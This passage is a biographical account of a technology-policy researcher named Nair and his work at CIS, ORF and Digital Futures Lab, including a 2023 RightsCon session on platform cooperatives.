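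CIS posted Nair's brief on 4 July 2022. The brief and its accompanying file are the latest items on his CIS account page.

### Digital Futures Lab

Nair probably moved to DFL between July 2022 and May 2023. The firm, founded by Urvashi Aneja, combines research with public events and "participatory foresight", in which groups work through possible futures together. In the first half of 2023 it brought together experts on AI and climate in Asia, hosted public discussions on technology and began forming a working group on generative AI.

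ORF's biography lists two posts for Nair there, research associate and project coordinator of the Responsible Technology Initiative. He mainly studied how the governance of technology affects public services, which followed from his writing about pandemic apps. He also worked on the platform economy and on technology in the courts, the latter a new subject for him. The biography doesn't give his joining date or describe the Initiative's work, so it is unclear what he coordinated. The earliest dated evidence of him at Digital Futures Lab is its newsletter *Issue #10*, from shortly before June 2023, which lists him as a research associate.

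The same newsletter announced DFL's year-long study of AI in the Indian courts, by Aneja and Dona Mathew. They argued that many organisations were introducing automated tools without proper deliberation or legislation, which made it hard to hold anyone responsible for harm. Nair is not credited as an author, and it is not known what his own work on judicial technology involved.

On 6 June 2023, Nair and Co-operatives UK, a British network of cooperatives, co-chaired a session on platform cooperatives at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology held that year in Costa Rica. This is his only activity at DFL with a known date. The speakers were Heira Hardiyanti of My Cool Class, an online teaching cooperative, Francesca Martinelli of Doc Servizi, an Italian cooperative for people in the performing arts, and Manu Chopra of Karya, an Indian company that provides paid data work. According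 to DFL, they discussed how they had started and developed platform cooperatives and the problems they had faced. Nair had researched such cooperatives at CIS, although none of his known publications there is about them.

No publication or post of Nair's after June 2023 is known, though he may well have published since.
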